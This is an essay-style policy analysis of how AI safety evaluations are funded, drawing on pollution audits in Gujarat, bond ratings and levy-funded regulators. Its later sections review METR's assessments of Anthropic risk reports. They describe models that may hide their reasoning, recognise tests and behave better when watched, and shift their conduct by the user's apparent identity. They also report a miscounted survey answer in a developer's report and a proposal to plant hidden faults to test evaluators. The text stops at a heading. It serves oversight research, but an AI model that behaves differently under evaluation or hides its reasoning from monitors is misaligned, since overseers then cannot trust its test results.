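A government that pays for checks can also decide what happens to the results. By the autumn of 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were by then reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. A White House official spoke of coordination problems.

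None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. But Samuelson's argument for funding a test with taxes assumes that everyone can use the results. Taxpayers are funding a private good if the centre shares those results only with the White House.

Governments also have reasons to want reassuring assessments of AI. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would establish CAISI in law. The centre's purposes would include measuring national security risks, keeping the country's lead in AI and accelerating "secure innovation and adoption". An official who has to both promote a technology and report its dangers has a milder version of Accenture's conflict of interest with Anthropic.

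Under the draft, the centre would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had given it, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. The centre could still publish periodic summaries of audit findings across the industry. These rules might make developers more willing to share evidence, but they would also leave insurers and hospitals with much less information.

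The text confirms the widely reported figure of $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, but it would only authorise the money. In the US, an authorisation sets out what Congress may spend on a programme, and a separate appropriation provides the cash. CAISI has been working with an appropriation but, FedScoop notes, without formal authorisation from Congress.

A narrower bill has moved further. The House science committee unanimously approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Samuelson's condition is hard to apply for a similar reason. It gives the right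 amount of testing only if someone can estimate each test's value, and estimates of how much a test reduces the chance of a disaster are mostly guesses.

UIDP, an association of universities and companies, expected Congress to split the larger draft into several bills and put a few provisions in the annual defence act. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the bill that would fund CAISI's parent department, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. An evaluator that waits for a yearly vote may get its money after the model it wanted to test is obsolete.

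The larger draft would also close the centre three years after becoming law unless Congress renewed it. A centre that might close can't convincingly promise the future audits that deter overstatement in the inspection game.

### Fees and pooled funds

A compulsory fee on the industry can avoid some of these delays. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI could charge licensed auditors and frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and CAISI could spend it without another vote in Congress. If five developers split an annual budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, a tenth of the average amount Anthropic expects to invest each year in its work with Accenture.

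These fees could cover only the centre's own costs. As in Illinois, each large developer would still have to hire its own auditor, though here the auditor would need a licence. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that people who suffer losses from an AI model could not make a claim against the auditor that checked it. That protection might attract more firms to auditing, but it removes one deterrent to leniency, so the system would have to rely more on the threat of losing a licence.

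A plan by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, published in Tech Policy Press in 2025, would pool the money for the assessments themselves. They were inspired by German businessmen who set up a joint inspection association after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. Frontier developers would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. For companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large listed companies pay for a financial audit.

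| Arrangement | Who pays | Who collects and allocates the money | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers, with some help from donors | An independent non-profit | The fund |
| Great American AI Act, fees | Large developers and licensed auditors | CAISI, through a Treasury account | Nobody, since the fees support CAISI's own work |
| Great American AI Act, audits | Each large developer | Nobody, since there is no pool | The developer, from licensed auditors |
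| EU AI Office contracts | Taxpayers | The European Commission | The European Commission |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund set entry requirements for assessors, such as experience in red-teaming and good internal security, and replace the assessor at each company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Industry and civil society representatives would advise the non-profit. Keeping the non-profit separate from the developers should also reduce the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool their money.

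A fund like this would change an evaluator's incentives more than a ban on result-based fees would. If the people who run the fund want accurate findings, an evaluator that depends on it would risk its whole income by softening a report. But a strict evaluator would have no other funder to turn to if developers gained control of the fund.

That concern is real because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to recruit the first members and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Forum and several philanthropic partners announced that fund in 2023 with more than $10 million for independent safety research, and an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The fund shows that competing developers can pay into a shared fund and let someone else handle the grants. But its starting budget was only about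 as much as a single company at the lower end of the range would pay under the new plan.

The formula for contributions also needs work. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, even if it trains some of the most capable models. Under a strict reading of the plan, the developer would pay much less than a rival that owns its data centres. A charge on revenue or total computing spending would spread the cost more fairly.

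A voluntary fund would also face the free-rider problem it is meant to solve. Suppose five developers each pay $30 million. If one leaves, it saves $30 million, and the fund still has $120 million to spend on developing tests and training evaluators, whose work may improve public trust in the whole industry, including the developer that left. The fund could respond by assessing only its members' models, so that customers would notice when a developer had no report. This would put pressure on developers whose customers care about safety but do little about the others, whose models bystanders may most need tested. Making those developers pay would require a compulsory levy, and testing their models would require a legal duty to accept the fund's evaluators.

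## Does the payer change what the auditor reports?

A pooled fund or a compulsory levy is harder to set up than a contract between a developer and an evaluator. Either is worth the trouble only if evaluators report differently when the company under test isn't paying them. Nobody seems to have tried both arrangements on the same AI models, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The best evidence comes from factories, mostly textile plants, in the Indian state of Gujarat.

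### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures what the plant releases into water and air, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme's rules already included several of the safeguards that supporters of developer payment recommend. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate. Yet auditors and plants both said plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

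Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants, 233 of them, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
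- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

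Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without the auditors expecting it. Auditors had reported that 93% of chimney readings for particulates (soot and dust) at those plants were within the legal limit. The back-checks found that 59% were over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have been inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

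Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings at these plants met the standard, while the auditors reported that about 84% did. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the change can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new scheme.

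About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

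Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. A more truthful AI evaluation would probably change a developer's behaviour only if it, too, was likely to lead to a penalty.

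The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner water and air, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive.

### Payment was only one of the changes

The experiment showed that a package of four changes worked. Every plant under the new rules got all four, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment is often cited as proof that auditors shouldn't take money from the companies they audit, but moving the payment to a pool may have caused most of the effect or very little of it.

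Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts of the reform would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a lenient auditor would still win more business. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could take the extra money and keep inventing figures.

There is some evidence that the parts of the new rules unrelated to who paid had an effect. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. Nobody randomised the timing, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a back-check there, which suggests that they feared being caught even where the plant still paid them.

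Accuracy pay can't be the whole explanation either. Real visits and laboratory tests cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making up the numbers, but the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500. On those averages, an auditor who cheated and was paid the lowest rate still came out 8,500 rupees ahead of an honest one paid the highest. Something else must have kept many auditors honest, most likely the fear of losing future work or their certificate.

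The choice of auditor appears to be a separate problem from payment. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews lessons for AI auditing from other industries. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to switch to lenient ones, and are less likely to return to a station that failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell the owner other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of supply-chain factories, monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. A central pool wouldn't prevent this leniency if it sent the same evaluator back to the same developer every year.

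Raji and colleagues conclude that companies should ideally neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. The evidence against letting companies choose their auditors is at least as strong as the evidence against letting them pay directly.

### When bond issuers started paying

Bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and until the 1970s investors paid for that judgement. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

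*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P tended to rate the same bond lower than Moody's did. Once S&P charged issuers as well, the difference disappeared. A stronger economy would have lifted both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

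The effect was fairly small. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. According to Jiang and colleagues, that cut the typical issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, so a conflict of interest is the natural explanation.

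But a higher rating can also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch and found that the ratings of agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies charging investors. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits. Bonsall attributes this to the private information an agency gets through its contract with the issuer. If S&P had been rating companies lower because it lacked information about them, learning more would have made its ratings both higher and more accurate.

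The two accounts can both be partly true. Better information would explain why predictions improved, but it does less to explain why ratings rose most where fees were higher. An AI developer may likewise show more to an evaluator it hires than to one it doesn't. But this is an argument for giving evaluators access rather than for having developers pay them, since a law or a fund's rules could require the developer to share the same information with an evaluator that somebody else pays.

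Comparisons of today's credit rating agencies don't consistently favor either issuer-paid or investor-paid ratings. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to spot default risk than Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, and worse at ranking borrowers by risk. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. The agencies also differ in other ways, including size and methods, which may matter more than who pays them.

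Investors can want flattering ratings too. Some must hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so they like a bond that pays a high yield and still has a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as such customers would want. An AI evaluator paid by businesses that already depend on a model might have a similar incentive, because a bad result would force its clients to change suppliers.

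When issuers pay some rating agencies and investors pay others, readers can compare their ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded a higher yield when the rating an issuer had paid for was more favorable than one from an agency paid by investors. A few AI evaluators funded by someone other than developers could similarly help customers judge the reports that developers pay for, even if developers still paid for most reports.

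Issuer payment has lasted for half a century, but that doesn't mean it produces the most accurate ratings. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) infers from its survival that it brings some economic benefit. In Bongaerts's model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (2019), agencies paid by investors produce more accurate ratings but still can't take over the market, partly because other investors free-ride on the ratings they publish. Developer payment could likewise become the norm in AI because it is the easiest way to collect money, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

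### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

The most expensive failure of issuer payment involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To create one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers. The top layer is paid first, so it can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if many of the loans are risky. The bank makes more money if more of the pool is rated AAA.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one major rating agency's records for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency's computer model estimated how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, and its analysts could then adjust the estimate. They raised it in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The lowest-scoring CDOs got the biggest increases. In the bottom fifth, the model put the AAA share at about 43%,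 but the agency approved 69%.

These adjustments seem to have lacked good reasons. Larger ones were followed by more downgrades, and neither the managers' experience nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments. Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4% of the AAA layers issued before April 2007 met the agency's published default standard for that rating. They estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its standard, these layers would have been rated BBB on average, several grades lower, and the CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

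The rating process gave banks many ways to apply pressure. They had free access to the rating agency's software, so they could design a deal to fit the model before asking for a rating. Sales documents often made the sale conditional on an AAA rating. A bank that couldn't agree with one agency could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. AI developers would be in a similar position if they could run an evaluator's tests in advance, choose which evaluator to hire, and drop an evaluator whose draft report disappointed them.

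*Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that, among CDOs issued before the financial crisis, AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Agencies also raised their ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions. This suggests that agencies relaxed their ratings to match each other and keep business, because rating shopping among honest agencies would not produce this result. The earlier calculation that three evaluators would almost never all clear a dangerous model assumed that their errors were independent, which may not hold if they compete for the same few developers.

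Still, the crisis doesn't show what would have happened if investors had been paying. Issuers had paid for ratings since the early 1970s without a failure on this scale. By the 2000s, the agencies had much more to gain from leniency. An investigation under the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that the top three agencies' annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, listed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings among the causes of Moody's failures, alongside flawed models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight.

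### Three ways to charge an industry

Bond issuers could hire a different rating agency. Under a compulsory levy, the industry still pays, but no company can choose its checker or stop paying it. Three American bodies work roughly like this, although they do different jobs.

| Body | Who pays | What the money buys | Approximate sum | Who controls the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Listed companies, brokers and dealers | Inspection of audit firms | Budget of $400 million in 2025 | The securities regulator |
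| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reactor operators and other licence holders | Licensing and inspection | Fees of $800 million in fiscal year 2025 | Congress |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug review | Drug companies | Review of new medicines | Fees of more than $1 billion a year | Congress, which renews the fees every five years |

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had also been paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. Companies still pay their own auditors, but listed companies above a minimum size now also fund the PCAOB through a levy based on their market value. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

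There is decent evidence that auditors do better work when they can be inspected. Some foreign governments didn't let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, and Raji and colleagues cite a study that found higher-quality audits from firms it could inspect than from firms it couldn't. Still, in its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB deliberately picks riskier ones to review.

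The NRC charges each operating reactor more than $5 million a year, plus an hourly rate ($318 in 2025) for work on a particular licence or plant. It has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site. They work beside the plant's staff every day, much as an embedded evaluator would, but they are government employees with a legal right of access, and the NRC reassigns them after at most seven years. The operator can't choose them, dismiss them or negotiate their pay. Companies can thus fund very close inspection without hiring the inspector. The effect of the fees on safety is harder to measure, because no similar group of American reactors has operated without them.

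Drug companies have paid for the FDA's reviews since 1992. In fiscal year 2025, an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million, and the company owed the fee when it applied, before it knew the result. In exchange for the fees, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. AI developers, who often give evaluators only days before a release, might willingly pay for faster reviews.

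Researchers disagree about whether safety suffered. The same audit office found that the FDA later withdrew about 3.5% of drugs approved in the eight years after the fees began, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. For drugs approved between 1997 and 2000, the rate was about 5.3%. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change these percentages a lot. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed their data. That finding is stronger evidence against rushed deadlines than against fees. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

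### How levy-funded bodies get captured

Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it is meant to control. A levy removes one means of capture, because a company can't threaten to hire a more lenient regulator. All three bodies have shown that a regulator can still be captured in other ways.

The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Staff at the firm used the lists to tidy up the paperwork for those audits before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The levy that funds the PCAOB did not prevent this, because the leak came through people who had moved, or hoped to move, to a firm that paid better. AI evaluators would be at least as vulnerable, because frontier developers pay far more than most evaluators can.

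The NRC's best-known lapse came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001, its staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year to look for cracks, but they let it run until February. When workers inspected the reactor, they found acid had eaten through the thick steel of its lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. One plant's fees were a tiny share of the NRC's income, so fear of losing them is an unlikely motive. The staff seem instead to have sympathised with a company they dealt with constantly.

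Drug companies have had more direct influence over the levy itself. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, and staff could lose their jobs if the fees lapsed. For the first ten years, the law allowed the FDA to spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm from drugs already on sale. Companies got the faster reviews they wanted, while safety monitoring, which mostly protected patients, had to rely on taxes. A levy on AI developers could similarly provide plenty of money for quick tests before a release and little for finding out what a model does afterwards.

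A levy also does not guarantee that the body it funds will survive. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the levy-funded PCAOB and give its work to the securities regulator, but the proposal failed on procedural grounds in the Senate.

### How much of this applies to AI

A levy gives each payer more leverage when there are few of them. Thousands of companies contribute to the PCAOB, so few of them could damage its finances alone. If five frontier developers split a levy equally, each would provide 20% of the money. They could also agree on a common position much more easily than thousands of listed companies. An AI levy would therefore need stronger protection than the PCAOB's, such as a formula fixed in law and a reserve large enough to outlast a dispute.

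Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the sample, and more of them wanted work from the pool than it could use. Random assignment is a weaker safeguard if only three organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. The developer will probably be tested by all three within a few years, and the fund can't easily drop one that does poor work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes time, which would suit AI. They also think a concentrated market can make auditors protect their reputations more carefully, but note that this hasn't been enough in American finance without outside oversight.

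With so few developers, researchers would also struggle to find out whether a reform had worked. Researchers in the Gujarat experiment needed hundreds of plants to detect its effects. They would learn very little from comparing two developers under new rules with three under old ones, so governments will have to choose a funding system without that kind of evidence.

A bigger obstacle is that AI evaluation lacks an agreed standard. In Gujarat, the limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could repeat the measurement at the same chimney. No such number separates a safe model from a dangerous one, so two honest evaluators can disagree about the same evidence.

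Suppose one evaluator in ten softens its reports, and a back-check by a second team contradicts 80% of the softened ones. If the back-check also contradicts 5% of honest reports, about a third of the contradicted evaluators will be honest. If honest disagreement is more common and the back-check contradicts 30% of honest reports, more than three-quarters of them will be. In that second case, a fund that cut pay for every contradiction would mostly punish honest evaluators, and would teach them to report whatever they expected the second team to find.

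Back-checks could still work for the parts of an evaluation that someone else can repeat. A second team can rerun a benchmark, recount incidents in a sample of logs or try to reproduce a sandbox escape. It would be much harder to check a judgement that a model's overall risk is acceptable, which is probably where a developer would most want its evaluator to be lenient.

An AI evaluator's mistakes can also stay hidden for longer. A back-check in Gujarat usually came within a couple of weeks, and a bad bond rating shows up when the borrower defaults. An evaluator that misses a rare but catastrophic danger may never be found out, because the danger may never materialise. Reputation can't do much to discipline such an evaluator, whether a developer or a fund pays it.

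Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea from the economist David Rahman that could help. Whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something from time to time and checks whether the monitor reports it. In AI, the body that pays or licenses evaluators could plant a hidden fault in a copy of a model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and see which evaluators find it. The body would learn within weeks which of them were looking properly. It would need a developer's help to prepare the model, though, and an evaluator that is good at finding planted faults might still miss dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

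## What outside evaluators add to developers' own tests

Planting faults in a model would show whether an evaluator is looking carefully, but not whether frontier developers miss anything worth finding. If developers' system cards and risk reports were accurate, the public would lose little from having fewer outside checks. The direct evidence on this from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, and other developers may be better or worse.

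### Reading system cards from outside

An outsider with no special access can still check whether the results in a system card support its conclusions. The Alignment Forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies often published results that looked strong, especially on biological and cyber threats, without explaining why those results were reassuring. A reader would need to know what score would have changed the developer's mind. The post also argues that the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities in testing and shared too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall was.

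Developers' reports, however accurate, hardly cover some topics. Reuel (2025) and 34 co-authors examined 186 developer reports published at model release and 183 evaluation sources published afterwards. They found that tests of general capability are widespread, but assessments of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices are uneven across the industry.

Finding out whether a published number is wrong requires seeing the records behind it, and Anthropic has let METR see some of those records.

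### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report argues for an overall conclusion about how dangerous a developer's models are. Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that help cause a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

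For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of danger. METR also interviewed key employees, asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which the report's argument depended, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

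METR agreed with the conclusion. Its main objection was to the claim that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, though it considered this unlikely given the model's limited abilities.

Much of the effect of METR's review came before publication. An earlier draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9, after Anthropic revised its report and answered other points privately. Someone who compared only the published documents would therefore underestimate METR's contribution. METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions, which ordinary readers could not do, and found them reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described some of what it had withheld about the differences between models.

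METR was more critical of the evidence for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it doubted Anthropic's alignment tests, because the model might have recognised them as tests and behaved better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Weeks of public use without a major incident had made METR more confident in the conclusion.

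Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out a hidden task. The error made the model look more dangerous than it was, so it didn't favor Anthropic. METR became slightly less worried about the hidden task but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

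### The sixteenth answer

The clearest factual correction came in spring 2026, when METR examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate scientific research. Most tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy for it, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, they could all have put the chance at 40%.

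Five employees first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate count was fifteen negative answers and one unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

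One answer out of sixteen doesn't matter much by itself, and METR still accepted that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who trusted the report would have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence, and might reach the wrong one about the next model by doing the same.

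### An estimate just below two

By the autumn, METR and Anthropic had a more important disagreement, about the threshold Anthropic's safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when capabilities improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

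*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the public version of its August risk report, acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

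The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but no measurement of this kind can distinguish the two, and readers would have understood "about two" very differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

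METR told the public about an important uncertainty that Anthropic had kept to itself, but the public can't check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less to gain from a particular answer.

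### Models under test

METR's worry that Opus 4.6 had recognised its tests applies to every developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations the possibility that models notice they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a developer can honestly report results that mislead both the public and the developer.

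Asking the model how it would behave doesn't solve the problem. Blandfort found almost no relation between how models predicted they would behave and how they did behave. Models also give different answers about even simple facts about themselves in different settings. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* tested this by giving models a professional role and asking how they had acquired their expertise. Models disclosed that they were AI in 30.8% of cases when playing a financial adviser, 3.5% when playing a neurosurgeon, and 1.1% when playing a small business owner. A developer that had tested only financial advice would have expected the neurosurgeon to disclose this almost nine times as often as it did. The models probably learned in training to give disclaimers about finance, but didn't learn to be honest about what they are in general.

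Models also respond to who seems to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (Transluce, August 2026), points out that some programming tools, including Claude Code, show the model the user's email address. The study ran Claude with 280 user identities in four groups of 70: famous people in AI, chosen with a focus on safety researchers; made-up names with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude predicted its own conduct in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and dealt with borderline requests. None of these tasks related to the user's identity.

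| Measure | Average shift for famous people in AI, compared with ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had just predicted | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | 0.11 points lower |
| Use of extra reasoning when predicting its conduct | 4.0 percentage points more often |

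These averages are too small to overturn a safety conclusion, but the shifts for some individuals were much larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI, it was 14 points more likely to treat requests as suspicious and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

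Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With Askell, 22 of the models expressed lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models seldom mentioned the user's identity or being in an evaluation in their written reasoning. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and being in an evaluation in 1.5%. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. A developer that searched the reasoning for signs of special treatment would find very few, even though the behaviour changed.

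Developers often fill their tests with invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real and important user. An outside evaluator doesn't automatically do better, because a well-known safety researcher who logs in under their own name is the kind of user for whom Claude behaved differently. An evaluator would add more by varying the user's apparent identity than by repeating the developer's test. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the few situations they tried, and they don't know why particular people have such large effects.

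### The Hugging Face incident

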